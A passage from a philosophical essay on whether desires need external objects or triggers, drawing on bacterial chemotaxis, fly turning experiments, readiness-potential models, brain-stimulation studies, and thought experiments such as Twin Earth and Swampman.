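In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) try to remove a similar tension within their own theory by distinguishing goal-directedness from self-directedness. Something is goal-directed if a field outside it guides it. It is self-directed, and so an agent, to the extent that it contains fields that guide its parts, and having more and deeper fields makes it more of an agent. A bacterium in the gradient would then be goal-directed but presumably not much of an agent, since it has few inner levels compared with a dog. The two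 accounts are therefore partly compatible, because the enactive definition is about agency and the field theory is mainly about goals.

But I think a real disagreement remains about how much the gradient contributes. A gradient is higher on one side than the other, but nothing in it makes "up" the direction to go. Babcock and McShea discuss an organism that swims towards light when young and, after a genetic switch, away from it later. They say this involves two goal-directed systems, one in which the light guides the organism and another in which some inner field controls the switch. That may be true, but on their account the same light can still guide an organism either way. Light or sugar is attractive because of how the organism responds to it, and that response depends on the organism's own structure.

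The cell's movement also matters more than the word "guidance" suggests. *E. coli* detects which way the concentration rises by swimming for a second or so and registering the change. A cell that stayed still in a steady gradient would register no change. In Macnab and Koshland's experiment, the sudden rise in concentration made the cells behave as though they were swimming up a gradient, although there was none. These facts fit the enactive view that the agent regulates its interaction with the environment.

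Still, the cell's structure doesn't contain information about where the sugar is. In a uniform liquid the cell wanders at random, and two identical cells in opposite gradients drift in opposite directions. The most sensible conclusion is that the cell determines its activity and which chemicals attract it, while the gradient determines where it ends up, so neither is the sole source of the goal.

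The gradient is also distinct from the object that produces it. If someone removes a lump of sugar from a dish, the gradient around it lasts for a while because sugar spreads slowly through still water. A gradient a millimetre across takes roughly ten minutes to fade. Bacteria will keep climbing it towards a place where there is no longer any lump, like the cat at the empty mousehole. They are still responding to dissolved sugar, which is real and outside them, but if their goal was to reach the lump, the object of that goal no longer exists. Bacteria climbing a fucose gradient had no food to reach in the first place.

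### Scrambling the match

The claim that the cell depends on its surroundings is still vague, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure one kind of dependence. They start from mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about the state of another. Most of the mutual information between an organism and its surroundings makes no difference to the organism. They call the part it needs to go on existing "semantic information".

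To find it, they imagine scrambling the correlations between the system and its surroundings while leaving the statistics of each unchanged, and then ask how much worse the system does at maintaining itself. Suppose 1,000 dishes each hold one cell, with food at either the north or the south end. Every cell's inner state matches the end where the food is, so the cell swims there, and 90% of such cells survive the day, which makes 900 survivors.

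Suppose the cells are then moved between dishes at random. The cells and the amount of food are unchanged, but only about half the cells are now set for the correct end. If 20% of the wrongly set cells survive, there will be about 450 + 100 = 550 survivors, so the match between cells and dishes had kept 350 more cells alive. If the cells' states also happened to match the colour of the dishes, scrambling that match alone would not reduce survival, so the information about colour would not be semantic.

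My example measures viability by counting survivors. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure it more generally, by how concentrated the system's possible states remain in a small range (in physical terms, how low their entropy stays). The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information one could keep without losing viability. In the example, it is one bit, enough to tell north from south. Real bacteria would soon correct themselves by sensing the new gradient, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert also have a version that scrambles the information a system picks up as it goes along.

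This makes counterfactual dependence measurable in principle. It also separates organisms from some other things that last. A rock may exist for a million years, but scrambling its correlations with its surroundings would do almost nothing to shorten that time. However, the measure depends heavily on circumstances. Information about sugar has no survival value for the cell in a rich broth where sugar is spread evenly, but the same cell may depend on it for its life in a thin gradient. It would be odd to say that the cell gains a goal when the broth runs low, so semantic information seems to be a better measure of how useful a system's contact with its surroundings is than of whether the system has goals.

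### Need without an object

Someone could accept all of this and still think the sugar is irrelevant. Torpedoes and bacteria both track things outside them, so the difference is that the bacterium has a metabolism and needs fuel, which are facts about the bacterium itself. On this objection, Jonas set out to explain why the outside world matters but instead showed that need alone explains the difference.

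Needing food and tracking it are different things, and an organism that has to search for its food requires both. Need arguably already involves the outside world, since the cell needs sugar or some other fuel and can't make it from nothing. But in the scrambling test, moving the cells between dishes leaves their metabolism, their need for food and the amount of food unchanged, and many more cells die. Being alive and needing sugar is therefore not enough to get the cell to it. Adler's mutants show that a cell can also track a sugar it can't use.

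But this reply doesn't successfully defend the externality requirement. The cell needs some fuel or other, not a particular sugar molecule, just as a person who wants relief from slooplessness doesn't want a particular boat. The cell needs fuel just as much when none is within reach. Its need does depend on the outside world in one way, because a cell that never took in anything from outside could not have grown. But that dependence would be the same if the fuel had seeped in through the membrane and the cell had never had to find anything.

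Need is also not the same as wanting. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C long before anyone knew it existed, and people want many things they don't need. Jonas explains well why things can go well or badly for a bacterium but not for a torpedo. But this gives us no reason to think that the bacterium wants sugar, unless we already accept that its need, together with its way of searching, amounts to wanting. Searching does add something to need, because it makes the cell's movements depend on where the sugar is. But a torpedo's movements depend on where its target is too, so anyone who thinks that the bacterium wants something and the torpedo doesn't must think that need turns searching into wanting. That view is possible, but none of the evidence about *E. coli* establishes it.

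## The fly in a blank arena and the stimulated brain

Schopenhauer thought that people need a motive to move, just as a billiard ball needs a push. On the triggering reading of the causal requirement, a change outside has to set off every volition, so an animal or a person whose surroundings stay the same should never begin to do anything. *E. coli* keeps running and tumbling in a uniform, unchanging liquid, but few people would call a tumble an act of will. A test of this reading therefore needs creatures with brains.

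### Half an hour in a white drum

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) tested the "robot-hypothesis" that a brain turns sensory input into movement by fixed rules, and that any variation that remains when the input is constant is noise.

Researchers glued female fruit flies by the head and thorax to small copper hooks. The next day they hung each fly in the middle of a white drum 58 millimetres across, lit evenly from behind. The fly could beat its wings but couldn't go anywhere. For 30 minutes, a meter attached to the hook recorded 20 times a second how hard the fly was twisting to the left or right.

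A fruit fly flying freely goes fairly straight and then turns abruptly, by up to 90 degrees in a twentieth of a second. When a fly is attached to the hook, these turns show up as short bursts of twisting force, and the researchers measured the intervals between them. Nobody can tell whether a free fly turned of its own accord or because something came into view. In the white drum, nothing came into view, and turning didn't change what the fly saw.

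Thirteen flies flew in the blank drum. Another thirteen flew in a drum with a single black stripe on its wall, and thirteen more in a drum with a wall covered evenly in dashes. For these two groups, a motor rotated the drum as the fly turned, so that the fly could steer.

The flies in the blank drum kept turning, though the analysis left out any fly that made fewer than 300 turns. Their turning counts against the triggering reading, unless the flies were responding to small disturbances that the researchers missed. The researchers did not control sounds, for example. The study's statistical analysis helps to rule out such responses.

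### Is it just noise?

If the fly's turns were the simplest kind of noise, the fly would have the same small chance of turning at every moment, like the clicks of a Geiger counter near a steady source. Maye and colleagues generated random series of this kind with the same average rates as the flies' turns. The real intervals between turns differed clearly from those in the random series, and more of them were long than this kind of noise would produce.

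That leaves a more complicated kind of noise, in which the chance of turning drifts at random. A fly might be restless for a while because of a draught or a random event in its body, and then calm down. A simulation of this process also produced long intervals, so the researchers tested whether the order of the intervals mattered, by shuffling each fly's intervals and comparing the structure of the shuffled sequence with the original. They could rule out a random order for the real flies but not for the simulation. Over long stretches of the record, the timing of a fly's turns depended partly on when it had turned before.

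Finally, they fitted mathematical models to part of each record and used them to predict the rest. Nonlinear models, which can describe how a small difference now grows into a large one later, predicted the flies' behaviour better than linear ones. The improvement was slight for the intervals, but the predictions were much better with the full record of twisting force. Maye and colleagues conclude that noise can't be the only source of the variation and that a mechanism in the fly's brain, which they call an initiator, produces the turns.

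The researchers did not find the mechanism. They tried a computer model with three linked generators, in which one activated the other two, one for left turns and one for right. They could adjust the model to behave like a fly or to show the nonlinear pattern, but not both at once.

The difference between noise and order matters less for the causal requirement than it did for the robot-hypothesis, because turns caused by random noise inside the fly's brain would also have had no external trigger. The statistics are useful here mainly because stray sounds and draughts would be unlikely to produce such lasting order in the fly's turns.

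The result also depends on drawing the boundary between internal and external at the body. A blank drum doesn't remove the signals that a fly's brain receives from its wings, muscles and gut, and some of these change whenever the fly turns or grows hungry. If the boundary is drawn at the brain, these signals are external, and the experiment doesn't show that the turns had no external trigger.

### What the fly might be after

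Maye and colleagues conclude from their result that "voluntariness" is a biological trait even in flies. This seems too strong. At some settings, a tap drips at irregular intervals even though the water pressure is constant and the timing of each drop depends on the ones before. The intervals are hard to predict, have an order that shuffling would destroy, and require no change outside the tap. Yet nobody thinks the tap acts voluntarily. Spontaneity in this sense means only that a movement originates inside the thing that moves, which can happen in things that have no wants.

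It would help to know that the fly was turning for a purpose. Maye and colleagues assume that the flies were highly motivated to escape, and note that the pattern of turns resembles an efficient search for rare, randomly scattered things. If the fly was looking for a way out, it was in the same position as the torpedo circling in an empty sea. But a pattern can be good for searching even when nothing is searching, just as a sprinkler can cover a lawn evenly without looking for dry grass.

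The evidence that a fly has a goal is better when it has something to steer by. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (2025) describes tethered flies walking on a ball floating on air, facing a bright or dark bar that moves as they turn. The flies kept to the same angle for days or weeks. A fly that returns to its old heading is persistent in Nagel's sense.

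A blank arena removes the possible triggers and most of the means of finding out what the fly wants. A fly that wanted to escape and one that was merely twitching in an orderly way might produce the same half-hour of data. This limits what an observer can learn, but it doesn't show that the fly needs a landmark to want something.

### Moving when one likes

Unlike flies, people can say what they were trying to do. In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke recorded the electrical activity of people's brains while they moved at irregular intervals of their own choosing. On average, a slow change in voltage, which they called the readiness potential, began a second or more before each movement. The American physiologist Benjamin Libet later asked people to watch a clock and report when they first felt the urge to move. The readiness potential began about 300 milliseconds or more before the reported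 urge, a result that started a long argument about free will. The causal requirement raises a different question, about what makes a person move at one moment rather than another when nothing external prompts the movement.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene proposed an answer in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012). In their version of Libet's task, a clock dial began to rotate at the start of each trial. After three seconds, participants could press a button whenever they felt like it, without planning the moment. They rarely waited longer than 20 seconds.

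In the model, a single quantity *x* stands for the activity of the parts of the brain that prepare movement. It starts each trial at zero, and the person moves when it reaches a threshold. Three things change it at every step:

- A constant push upwards, the "imperative", which reflects the demand to move at some point in the trial.
- Random noise, which may push it up or down.
- A leak, which removes a fixed proportion of whatever has built up.

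Suppose, for example, that the imperative adds 10 units per second to *x* and that half of *x* leaks away per second. Without noise, *x* would rise towards 20, where the leak is also 10 units per second. If the threshold is 27, the imperative alone would never make the person move. But once *x* is near 20, the person moves whenever noise happens to raise it by about 7.

On this account, the readiness potential is largely a result of how researchers average their recordings. They line up the trials at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before. Movement starts when *x* crosses a threshold, and *x* has to be rising shortly before it does so. The average therefore rises towards the movement, even if *x* had gone up and down aimlessly until then. If so, the early part of the readiness potential need not be a sign that the brain has already decided to move.

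Schurger and colleagues fitted the model to how long people waited, then used the same settings to predict the shape of the readiness potential. The prediction closely matched the average recording from 14 participants (r² = 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match). The team also reasoned that if brain activity constantly drifts up and down, people should react fastest when it happens to be near the threshold already. To test this, they ran 150 more trials in which a click sometimes interrupted the participant, who then had to press the button as fast as possible. In the half-second before the click, the recordings for the fastest third of responses differed from those for the slowest third, in the direction of a readiness potential. This difference couldn't reflect preparation for the click, because participants had no way to predict it.

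### What the instruction contributes

In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) argue that noise contributes less to movement in the model than is often claimed. They ran the model 10,000 times with the original settings. In 52.7% of the runs, *x* crossed the threshold within the first five seconds, while the imperative was still driving it up. When they set the imperative to zero and lowered the threshold to compensate, the model still produced something shaped like a readiness potential, but the waiting times no longer looked like those of real people. They add that the evidence for the noise is only indirect, and that a model with no randomness during the build-up can explain the data in a similar way.

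Other findings have complicated the model without replacing it. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, revised the model so that its noise drifts slowly, as real brain activity does. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, gave participants a reason to act by letting them skip ahead when they got tired of waiting for a target to appear. Participants' brain activity became less variable from trial to trial before they chose to skip. The model reproduces this effect only with an extra assumption. *Probing for intentions* (2025) describes the function of the readiness potential as still contested.

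Bogler and colleagues' point about the imperative matters most for the causal requirement, since the imperative comes from outside, from the experimenter who asked participants to press the button. The start of each trial is also a change in their surroundings, and in the model it starts *x* rising. A defender of the triggering reading could say that the clock sets off the movement after a delay.

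The intention to press the button at some point in the trial has an outside trigger, but the decision to press it now is a separate volition. *The performance of mind* (2026) makes a similar distinction, pointing out that Libet's participants had already decided to move before the readiness potential began and had left only the exact time open. Someone can move in the seventh second of a trial without anything outside happening in that second. If the start of the clock still counts as the trigger, then a trigger no longer explains why a volition occurs when it does, and the triggering reading becomes harder to distinguish from the formative one.

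William James described an everyday version in 1890. A man lies in bed on a freezing morning, knowing that he ought to get up but unable to make himself do it. Then he finds that he has got up, though the room is as cold as before. James thought that the man's mind had wandered from the cold for a moment, which let the idea of getting up take effect. Schopenhauer could accept this, since he allows thoughts to be motives, but he would then have to say that the motive was already at work inside the man's head.

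Self-paced movements can still have objects. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) had 36 people press a button at their own pace and varied how predictable the sensory result was. They found that the readiness potential reflects what the person expects the press to bring about. So an act can be directed at a definite result even when nothing outside the person prompts it and the result doesn't exist yet.

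### A desire to lick one's lips

Asking someone to act freely on request is slightly absurd. The psychologist Patrick Haggard compares it to ordering people to "have free will now!" Surgeons can avoid this problem when they stimulate the brains of awake patients to find out which parts to leave alone.

Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, stimulated the brains of seven patients who were having brain tumours removed. When they stimulated the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulation on the left side made them want to move their lips or talk. One patient said, "I felt a desire to lick my lips", according to Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*. Discover magazine reports that a 76-year-old man said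 he had wanted to roll his tongue in his mouth. The researchers had not suggested words such as "desire" and "will" to the patients.

None of these patients moved, but with a stronger current they believed they had. The man who had wanted to lick his lips said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" Electrodes on the muscles had recorded no activity. When Desmurget and his colleagues instead stimulated the premotor cortex, which lies further forward, patients moved their mouths or limbs and firmly denied having done so.

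The patient numbers are small. *In search of the conscious will* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that three of the seven patients received parietal stimulation and four received premotor stimulation. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* gives the number of parietal patients as four, and notes that in one of them the tumour was close to the stimulated spot and might have changed how that part of the brain was organised.

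Stimulating the anterior midcingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, produced something closer to resolve. *The Will to Persevere Induced by Electrical Stimulation of the Human Cingulate* (Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues, 2013) reports on two men with severe epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes, some of them in this region, to find the source of their seizures. *Electric Brain Stimulation Triggers Eye-of-the-Tiger Effect* (Yong, 2013) describes their reactions. The first man's chest tightened and his heart sped up. He said it was like heading for a storm on the far side of a hill and having to find a way through. When Parvizi asked whether this was good or bad, the man said it was more of a positive thing, "push harder, push harder, push harder to try and get through this". The second man worried that something bad was about to happen and felt that he had to fight his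 way through it.

Both men had the feeling every time the team stimulated that site, and never on sham trials, when the team followed the same procedure with the current off. Stimulation five millimetres away did not produce it. The neurologist William Seeley, who was not involved, told Quanta Magazine (2013) that the patients had a sense of "the need to act, the need to endure".

Stimulating the cingulate cortex doesn't usually produce a feeling of determination. In *Function of the Human Cingulate Cortex* (2026), the most common responses were bodily sensations such as numbness and tingling, with 99 instances. *Switch-Off response to mid-cingulate cortex stimulation* (2025) describes a patient who became less alert and less able to move, which is nearly the reverse of determination. Two similar reports of determination are enough to show that current can produce the feeling, but not that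 producing it is this region's function.

### The electrode and the lips

The causal requirement is easy to defend against these studies. A surgeon switched on an electrode outside the patient's brain and the urge followed, so the triggering reading is satisfied wherever one draws the boundary.

That is correct, but it makes the requirement much less interesting, because it was supposed to tie a creature's volitions to the things it deals with. The man with the parietal electrode wanted to lick his lips. His desire was not about the electrode, which he couldn't feel.

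In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe gave a good example of the difference between a state's cause and its object. A child sees a scrap of red cloth on the stairs and asks what it is. His nurse says it is a bit of satin, but he hears "a bit of Satan" and is terrified. The object of his fear is the cloth, but its cause is the nurse's remark.

In Anscombe's example, the child perceives both the cause and the object. The stimulated patient perceives only the object, so his case separates the two more completely. Dry lips or the mention of lemons might have given him the same desire, so the cause can change while the object stays the same. He also could not have worked out from the desire alone that it came from an electrode.

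The object of a desire is usually easier to identify from what would satisfy the desire than from what produced it or would end it. Switching off the current would presumably have ended the patient's desire, but it would not have given him what he wanted. Bertrand Russell tried to define the object of a desire as whatever ends it. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point in reply: if I want an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away my appetite, it doesn't follow that I wanted the punch.

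The patient's case also counts against Schopenhauer's view that the cause of a want is the same as its object. They often are the same, as when someone sees a plum and wants that plum. But this is a fact about how perception usually leads to desire, and the electrode bypasses perception. Schopenhauer could say that the current was a stimulus and not a motive, since it didn't work through cognition, but he would then have to accept that a stimulus can make someone want something.

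The object of the cingulate patients' feeling is harder to identify. The first man compared it to a storm but didn't believe that one was coming, and no challenge in the room accounted for it. Like the man who wakes at four in the morning full of dread, he had a feeling that suits a certain kind of object, without it being about anything in particular. The feeling may have been determination, which suits a difficulty to overcome, but he couldn't name any such difficulty.

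The urge may not require a surgeon's stimulation either. Epileptic seizures are also abnormal electrical activity, and they often begin with no outside trigger. If a small seizure affected the same cells in the same way, the patient would presumably feel the same urge without any change outside him. The stimulation studies don't demonstrate this, since every urge in them followed a current from outside, but they make it hard to see what the current's outside origin adds to the urge.

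### Old habits and felt urges

Another reply is that these tendencies came from earlier dealings with the world. The man who wanted to lick his lips had done so thousands of times, and only someone who has learned a language wants to talk. Even the flies, which were a day or two old, had ancestors that found food by turning. This may well be true, but anyone who makes this reply gives up the triggering reading and defends only the formative one. These experiments can't test the formative reading, because every subject had a history before the experiment began.

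A more direct objection is that an urge is not yet a will. A person can feel an urge to shout in a library without deciding to shout. In Schopenhauer's view, a volition that is still forming is only a wish, and only the deed proves that it has become a decision. The parietal patients did not act, so by this standard nothing proved that they had decided. In 1991 the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated a different region, the supplementary motor area, and their patients felt urges that were hard to resist. These urges seemed alien to the patients, which makes them more like itches than intentions. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, a stronger current at the same point made the relevant muscles contract.

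The parietal patients described their urges differently, as things they themselves wanted. But *Free will debates* points out that nobody tested whether they could tell an artificial desire from one of their own. If a patient could always pick out the artificial desires, they might be only imitations of wanting, but if he couldn't, it would be hard to deny that he had really wanted to lick his lips while the current was on.

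This objection is weaker against the causal requirement than against larger claims about free will. The requirement is meant to cover every volition, including wants that lead to nothing, so a brief and pointless desire is enough to test it. If only decisions that end in action count, the button press in Schurger's experiment is better evidence, because people made it on purpose and no external cue told them when to press.

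The counterfactual reading seems to fit the flies and Schurger's participants better than the cingulate patients. The flies would have turned on a different schedule if there had been a stripe on the wall, and Schurger's participants pressed the button at once when they heard a click. Both could respond to their surroundings even when nothing there was prompting them to act. In the cingulate patients' sham trials, the same people stood around the bed and went through the same routine, but the feeling of determination didn't come without the current. These trials suggest that the feeling depended on the current and on little else in the room. Nobody seems to have kept the current on while changing something that should matter to a determined man, for example by telling him that the danger had passed.

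## The brain in a vat and the accidental duplicate

Philosophers have tested whether a being needs a past to want anything by imagining beings whose past is missing or very strange. Most of these thought experiments were originally about meaning and belief, and the best-known one changes only one substance.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, describes Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and rain are a liquid with a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. People there call it "water". It tastes like water and "quenches thirst like water", and in 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam holds that an English speaker on Earth in 1750 was talking about H₂O when he said "water", while his double on Twin Earth was talking about XYZ, even if the two men had exactly the same feelings and silent thoughts.

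His reason is that someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" uses "water" to mean whatever is the same liquid as the one in the glass. Scientists have to find out which samples are the same liquid, which may take centuries. XYZ was therefore never water, even when every English speaker would have called it water.

Content externalism is the view that what a mental state is about depends partly on things outside the person. Frances Egan notes in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* that the philosopher Tyler Burge applies it to desires as well as beliefs. Suppose the thirsty woman has a double on Twin Earth, and both "want water". On this view, the woman wants H₂O and her double wants XYZ. If someone secretly swapped their glasses, both would quench their thirst, but neither would get what she wanted.

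That sounds wrong for thirst. A thirsty person mostly wants relief from her thirst, and XYZ would provide it. Another of Putnam's examples suits desire better. He can't tell an elm from a beech, but he still means elms by "elm" because others in his community know the difference. If he ordered an elm for his garden and the nursery sent a beech, he would not have what he wanted, even if he never found out. A person's surroundings seem to determine the objects of some wants more than others.

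### A fear of arthritis

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extends the argument to the social environment. A man who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor he is afraid that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge asks us to imagine the same man, with the same body, sensations and physical history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. In that community the word doesn't mean arthritis. Burge concludes that the man would have no thoughts about arthritis there, and that his fear would be about something else.

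The man's thigh hurts in the same way in both communities. If Burge is right, other people's use of a word can change what someone fears without changing how anything feels to him.

McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks Burge's argument falls far short of showing what people on either side of the debate have claimed it shows. One could say, for instance, that the man has his own slightly mistaken idea of arthritis, as a stiffness that can affect thighs as well as joints, and that he fears the same thing in both communities. But even on Burge's interpretation, he is afraid in both communities and only the object of his fear differs.

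Putnam makes the stronger claim that being jealous of someone, in the ordinary sense, entails that the person exists. Jealousy would then meet the externality requirement by definition. But a husband can be intensely jealous of a lover his wife has never had. Putnam would have to say that this isn't jealousy in the ordinary sense, which seems to be a point about the phrase "jealous of" and not about what the husband can feel.

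### What a brain in a vat wants

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagined a universe containing only brains in a vat and the automatic machinery that looks after them. A computer sends the brains signals that give them experiences like ours. Nobody built any of this, and the brains have never had bodies.

Putnam argued that such a brain could not think about trees or vats. He compared it to an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has no connection to him. In the same way, a mental image that resembles a tree is not about trees unless something connects it to them. Putnam concluded that we can know we are not brains of this kind, since a brain that thought "I am a brain in a vat" would not be thinking about real vats.

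In *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Ludwig (1992) describes a common response, that nobody would then know what his own words mean, and argues that this doesn't follow. The brain might likewise seem not to know what it wants. But if it says "I want water", it uses "water" with whatever meaning the word has for it, so it can hardly pick the wrong meaning.

A brain in a vat that "wants water" might want one of two things, or nothing at all. Putnam suggested that the brain's word "tree" might refer to whatever feature of the computer program produces its experiences of trees. By that reasoning, the brain wants the feature that produces experiences of water, and it gets what it wants whenever the computer gives it the experience of a drink. Alternatively, it might want a clear liquid that relieves a dry throat. In that case, its want remains unsatisfied even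 when it feels refreshed, because it has no throat and has never drunk anything. A third possibility is that its state has no object and is not really a want.

The fluid in the vat is presumably mostly water, so the brain has been in contact with water all its life. But that water doesn't influence when the brain thinks "water" or what it tries to do about water. Contact with a thing is therefore not enough to direct a state at it. The thing must also help explain the thoughts and efforts that concern it.

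Wanting a particular thing also doesn't require contact with it. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev predicted the element now called gallium, and a chemist could have wanted a sample before anyone isolated it in 1875. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, who agreed with much of Putnam's view, accepted that people can learn the word "moon" without seeing the moon. He insisted only that thought as a whole must rest on some direct contact with things.

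It also matters how the brain came to be in the vat. If surgeons had removed the thirsty woman's brain last night, her thoughts this morning would still be about real water, because she learned about water from real taps. That is formative dependence. And no brain connected to a computer is really isolated, since the computer lies outside the brain and constantly affects it. (Whether things in a simulation can count as external objects is a separate question.)

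### A copy without a past

In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" goes home and seems to greet Davidson's friends and write articles on philosophy. Davidson said that it can't recognise his friends because it has never met them, and that he couldn't see how it had any thoughts. In his view, a creature made by accident could still come to think, but Swampman would first need time to build up a history of dealings with the world.

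The philosopher Ruth Millikan had described an accidental double in 1984 and said that it would have "no ideas, no beliefs, no intentions, no aspirations, no fears, and no hopes". In *On Swampkinds* (2014, first published in 1996), Millikan explains that Davidson was mainly concerned with Swampman's missing personal history, while she was more concerned with its missing evolutionary history.

Millikan explains what she calls proper functions by natural selection, as Lorenz did with the cat's claws. On her theory, a desire's function is to help bring about what is desired. Swampman's states have no such function because selection didn't produce them. Millikan says that thinking is no more the function of his brain than making good soup for a cannibal would be. Karen Neander, who wrote *Swampman meets swampcow* (1996), has a similar view of functions.

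Fred Dretske relied on learning instead. In his sense, a state indicates something if, in the relevant circumstances, it never occurs without that thing. Because indication is never mistaken, it isn't yet representation. Suppose a state in a rat's brain occurs only when a light is on, and pressing a lever while the light is on brings water. Conditioning connects this state to pressing the lever because the state indicates the light. From then on, the state has the function of indicating the light, and it can fail to do so. Unlike the functions of a thermostat's parts, which its designer assigns, this function comes from the rat's own past.

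Both theories turn the causal requirement into a formative one. For Dretske the shaping happens through the animal's own learning, and for Millikan through its ancestors' survival. Millikan also requires a suitable personal history if a thought is to refer to something. The imaginary cases differ in which of these conditions they meet:

| Being | Evolutionary history | Past experience of water | Responds to water now |
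|---|---|---|---|
| The thirsty woman at home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her brain, put in a vat last night | Yes | Yes | No |
| A brain grown in a vat from human cells | Yes | No | No |
| Her accidental duplicate | No | No | Yes |
| A brain in a vat that arose by chance | No | No | No |

### Reaching for a glass

Suppose lightning makes a copy of the thirsty woman, and the copy appears next to a picnic table with a glass of water on it. The copy's blood is as concentrated as the woman's and her throat is as dry. The copy sees the glass and reaches for it. If someone moves the glass, her hand follows. If someone tells her it contains vinegar, she stops.

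The sight of the glass triggers her movement, and she would have moved differently if the glass had been elsewhere. Her reach is also plastic and persistent, so it is goal-directed by the usual tests, and the only thing she lacks is a history.

On Millikan's view, the accidental duplicate isn't reaching for anything. If she knocks the glass over, she hasn't failed, except by the standards of someone watching. This is very hard to believe if she then swears and looks around for a cloth. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of naturalistic colleagues, most of whom gave Swampman as their reason for rejecting theories like Millikan's. That shows how strong the intuition is, though intuitions about such a far-fetched case may be weak evidence. Biologists object that even a single haemoglobin molecule can't form just by throwing the right parts together, because it takes a long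 series of reactions in the right order.

Dretske's theory allows the duplicate to acquire goals by learning. But then her first reach would have no goal and her tenth might have one, although almost the same thing happens in her brain each time. It is also unclear what she has to learn. Her brain already connects the sight of a glass with reaching as firmly as the original's does, so a drink could at most help maintain the connection. Dretske's account of basic desires fits her better. He took the object of such a desire to be whatever outcome the desire makes rewarding, and her thirst would make even her first drink rewarding.

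Perhaps the dispute is only about words, and the duplicate wants water in one sense but not in another. Millikan raises this possibility with William James's story about campers who argued over whether a man had gone round a squirrel. He had circled its tree, but the squirrel had kept its belly towards him throughout. Millikan replies that more is at stake in Swampman's case. Human beings resemble each other because they share ancestors and selection has kept them similar, so psychologists can learn about most people by studying a few. An accidental duplicate resembles only the person it copies. We can infer from the original that it salivates at food, but Millikan thinks no science covers both it and the rest of us.

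This seems a good reason not to call the duplicate human, but it is less clearly a reason to deny that she wants a drink. A doctor could explain her reach by the state of her blood and her brain's response to it, without mentioning ancestry, and would explain the original woman's reach in the same way.

Millikan's stronger argument is that the duplicate's present dispositions can't determine what its thoughts are about. Its actual behaviour is a poor guide, because it may never deal with molybdenum again, and it may once mistake its wife's sister for its wife and never discover the error. So we have to ask what it would do in other situations, and we need to know which situations count. It would fail to recognise its wife in a perfect disguise, and it would mistake a mechanical rabbit for a real one. We want to exclude such situations as abnormal, but Millikan thinks that only a creature's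 history can make some conditions normal for it and others not.

In the picnic table case, the argument shows that nothing in the duplicate settles whether she wants H₂O or any liquid that would quench her thirst. But it may be enough that she wants *something to drink*, which is still a want. History can also fail to settle exactly what an animal is after. A frog's ancestors survived by snapping at flies, which were both food and small, dark, moving things. Philosophers still disagree about which of these the frog is after, but none of them concludes that it is after nothing.

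### What duplicates share

Some philosophers hold that duplicates share a kind of content, called narrow content, whatever their surroundings. In Jerry Fodor's version, it is a rule that determines the object of a thinker's thought from her surroundings. The rule that the thirsty woman shares with her double gives H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. If only present surroundings count, the rule immediately gives the duplicate in the swamp an object, the water in front of her. But it gives no object where there are no surroundings, so it can't show that an isolated brain would want anything.

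Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued more boldly in 2002 that one kind of intentionality, which they called phenomenal intentionality, depends only on what a subject's experience is like. When someone sees a picture hanging crooked, her duplicate in a vat also seems to see a crooked picture and believes that it is crooked. The duplicate's belief is false because there is no picture, but it is still a belief about how a picture hangs. Brian Loar argued in 2003 that seeing a lemon and hallucinating one can have the same felt directedness, although only the first has a lemon as its object. These philosophers can accept that surroundings determine which liquid "water" names.

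On this view, the duplicate in the swamp wants to drink as soon as she has experiences. A brain that has always been in a vat never gets a drink, but it can still want one.

The idea predates its name. Crane reports that in 1901 Edmund Husserl held that when we think of the god Jupiter, the object of our thought exists neither inside nor outside the mind. Putnam's ant poses a problem for this tradition, because an experience on its own might seem to be no more about a glass than the ant's trail is about Churchill. One answer is that the trail needs an interpreter, while the woman's experience already seems to her to be of a glass. This describes the experience's directedness correctly but doesn't explain it.

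Phenomenal intentionality also depends on consciousness. If wanting is based on phenomenal intentionality, we cannot tell whether a system has goals just by inspecting its relations to its surroundings. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* allows that a theory like Millikan's might leave Swampman with phenomenal states but no others. If those states are directed in their own right, he would have some contentful states after all, which may be a problem for such a theory.

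### What a want is about, and whether there is one

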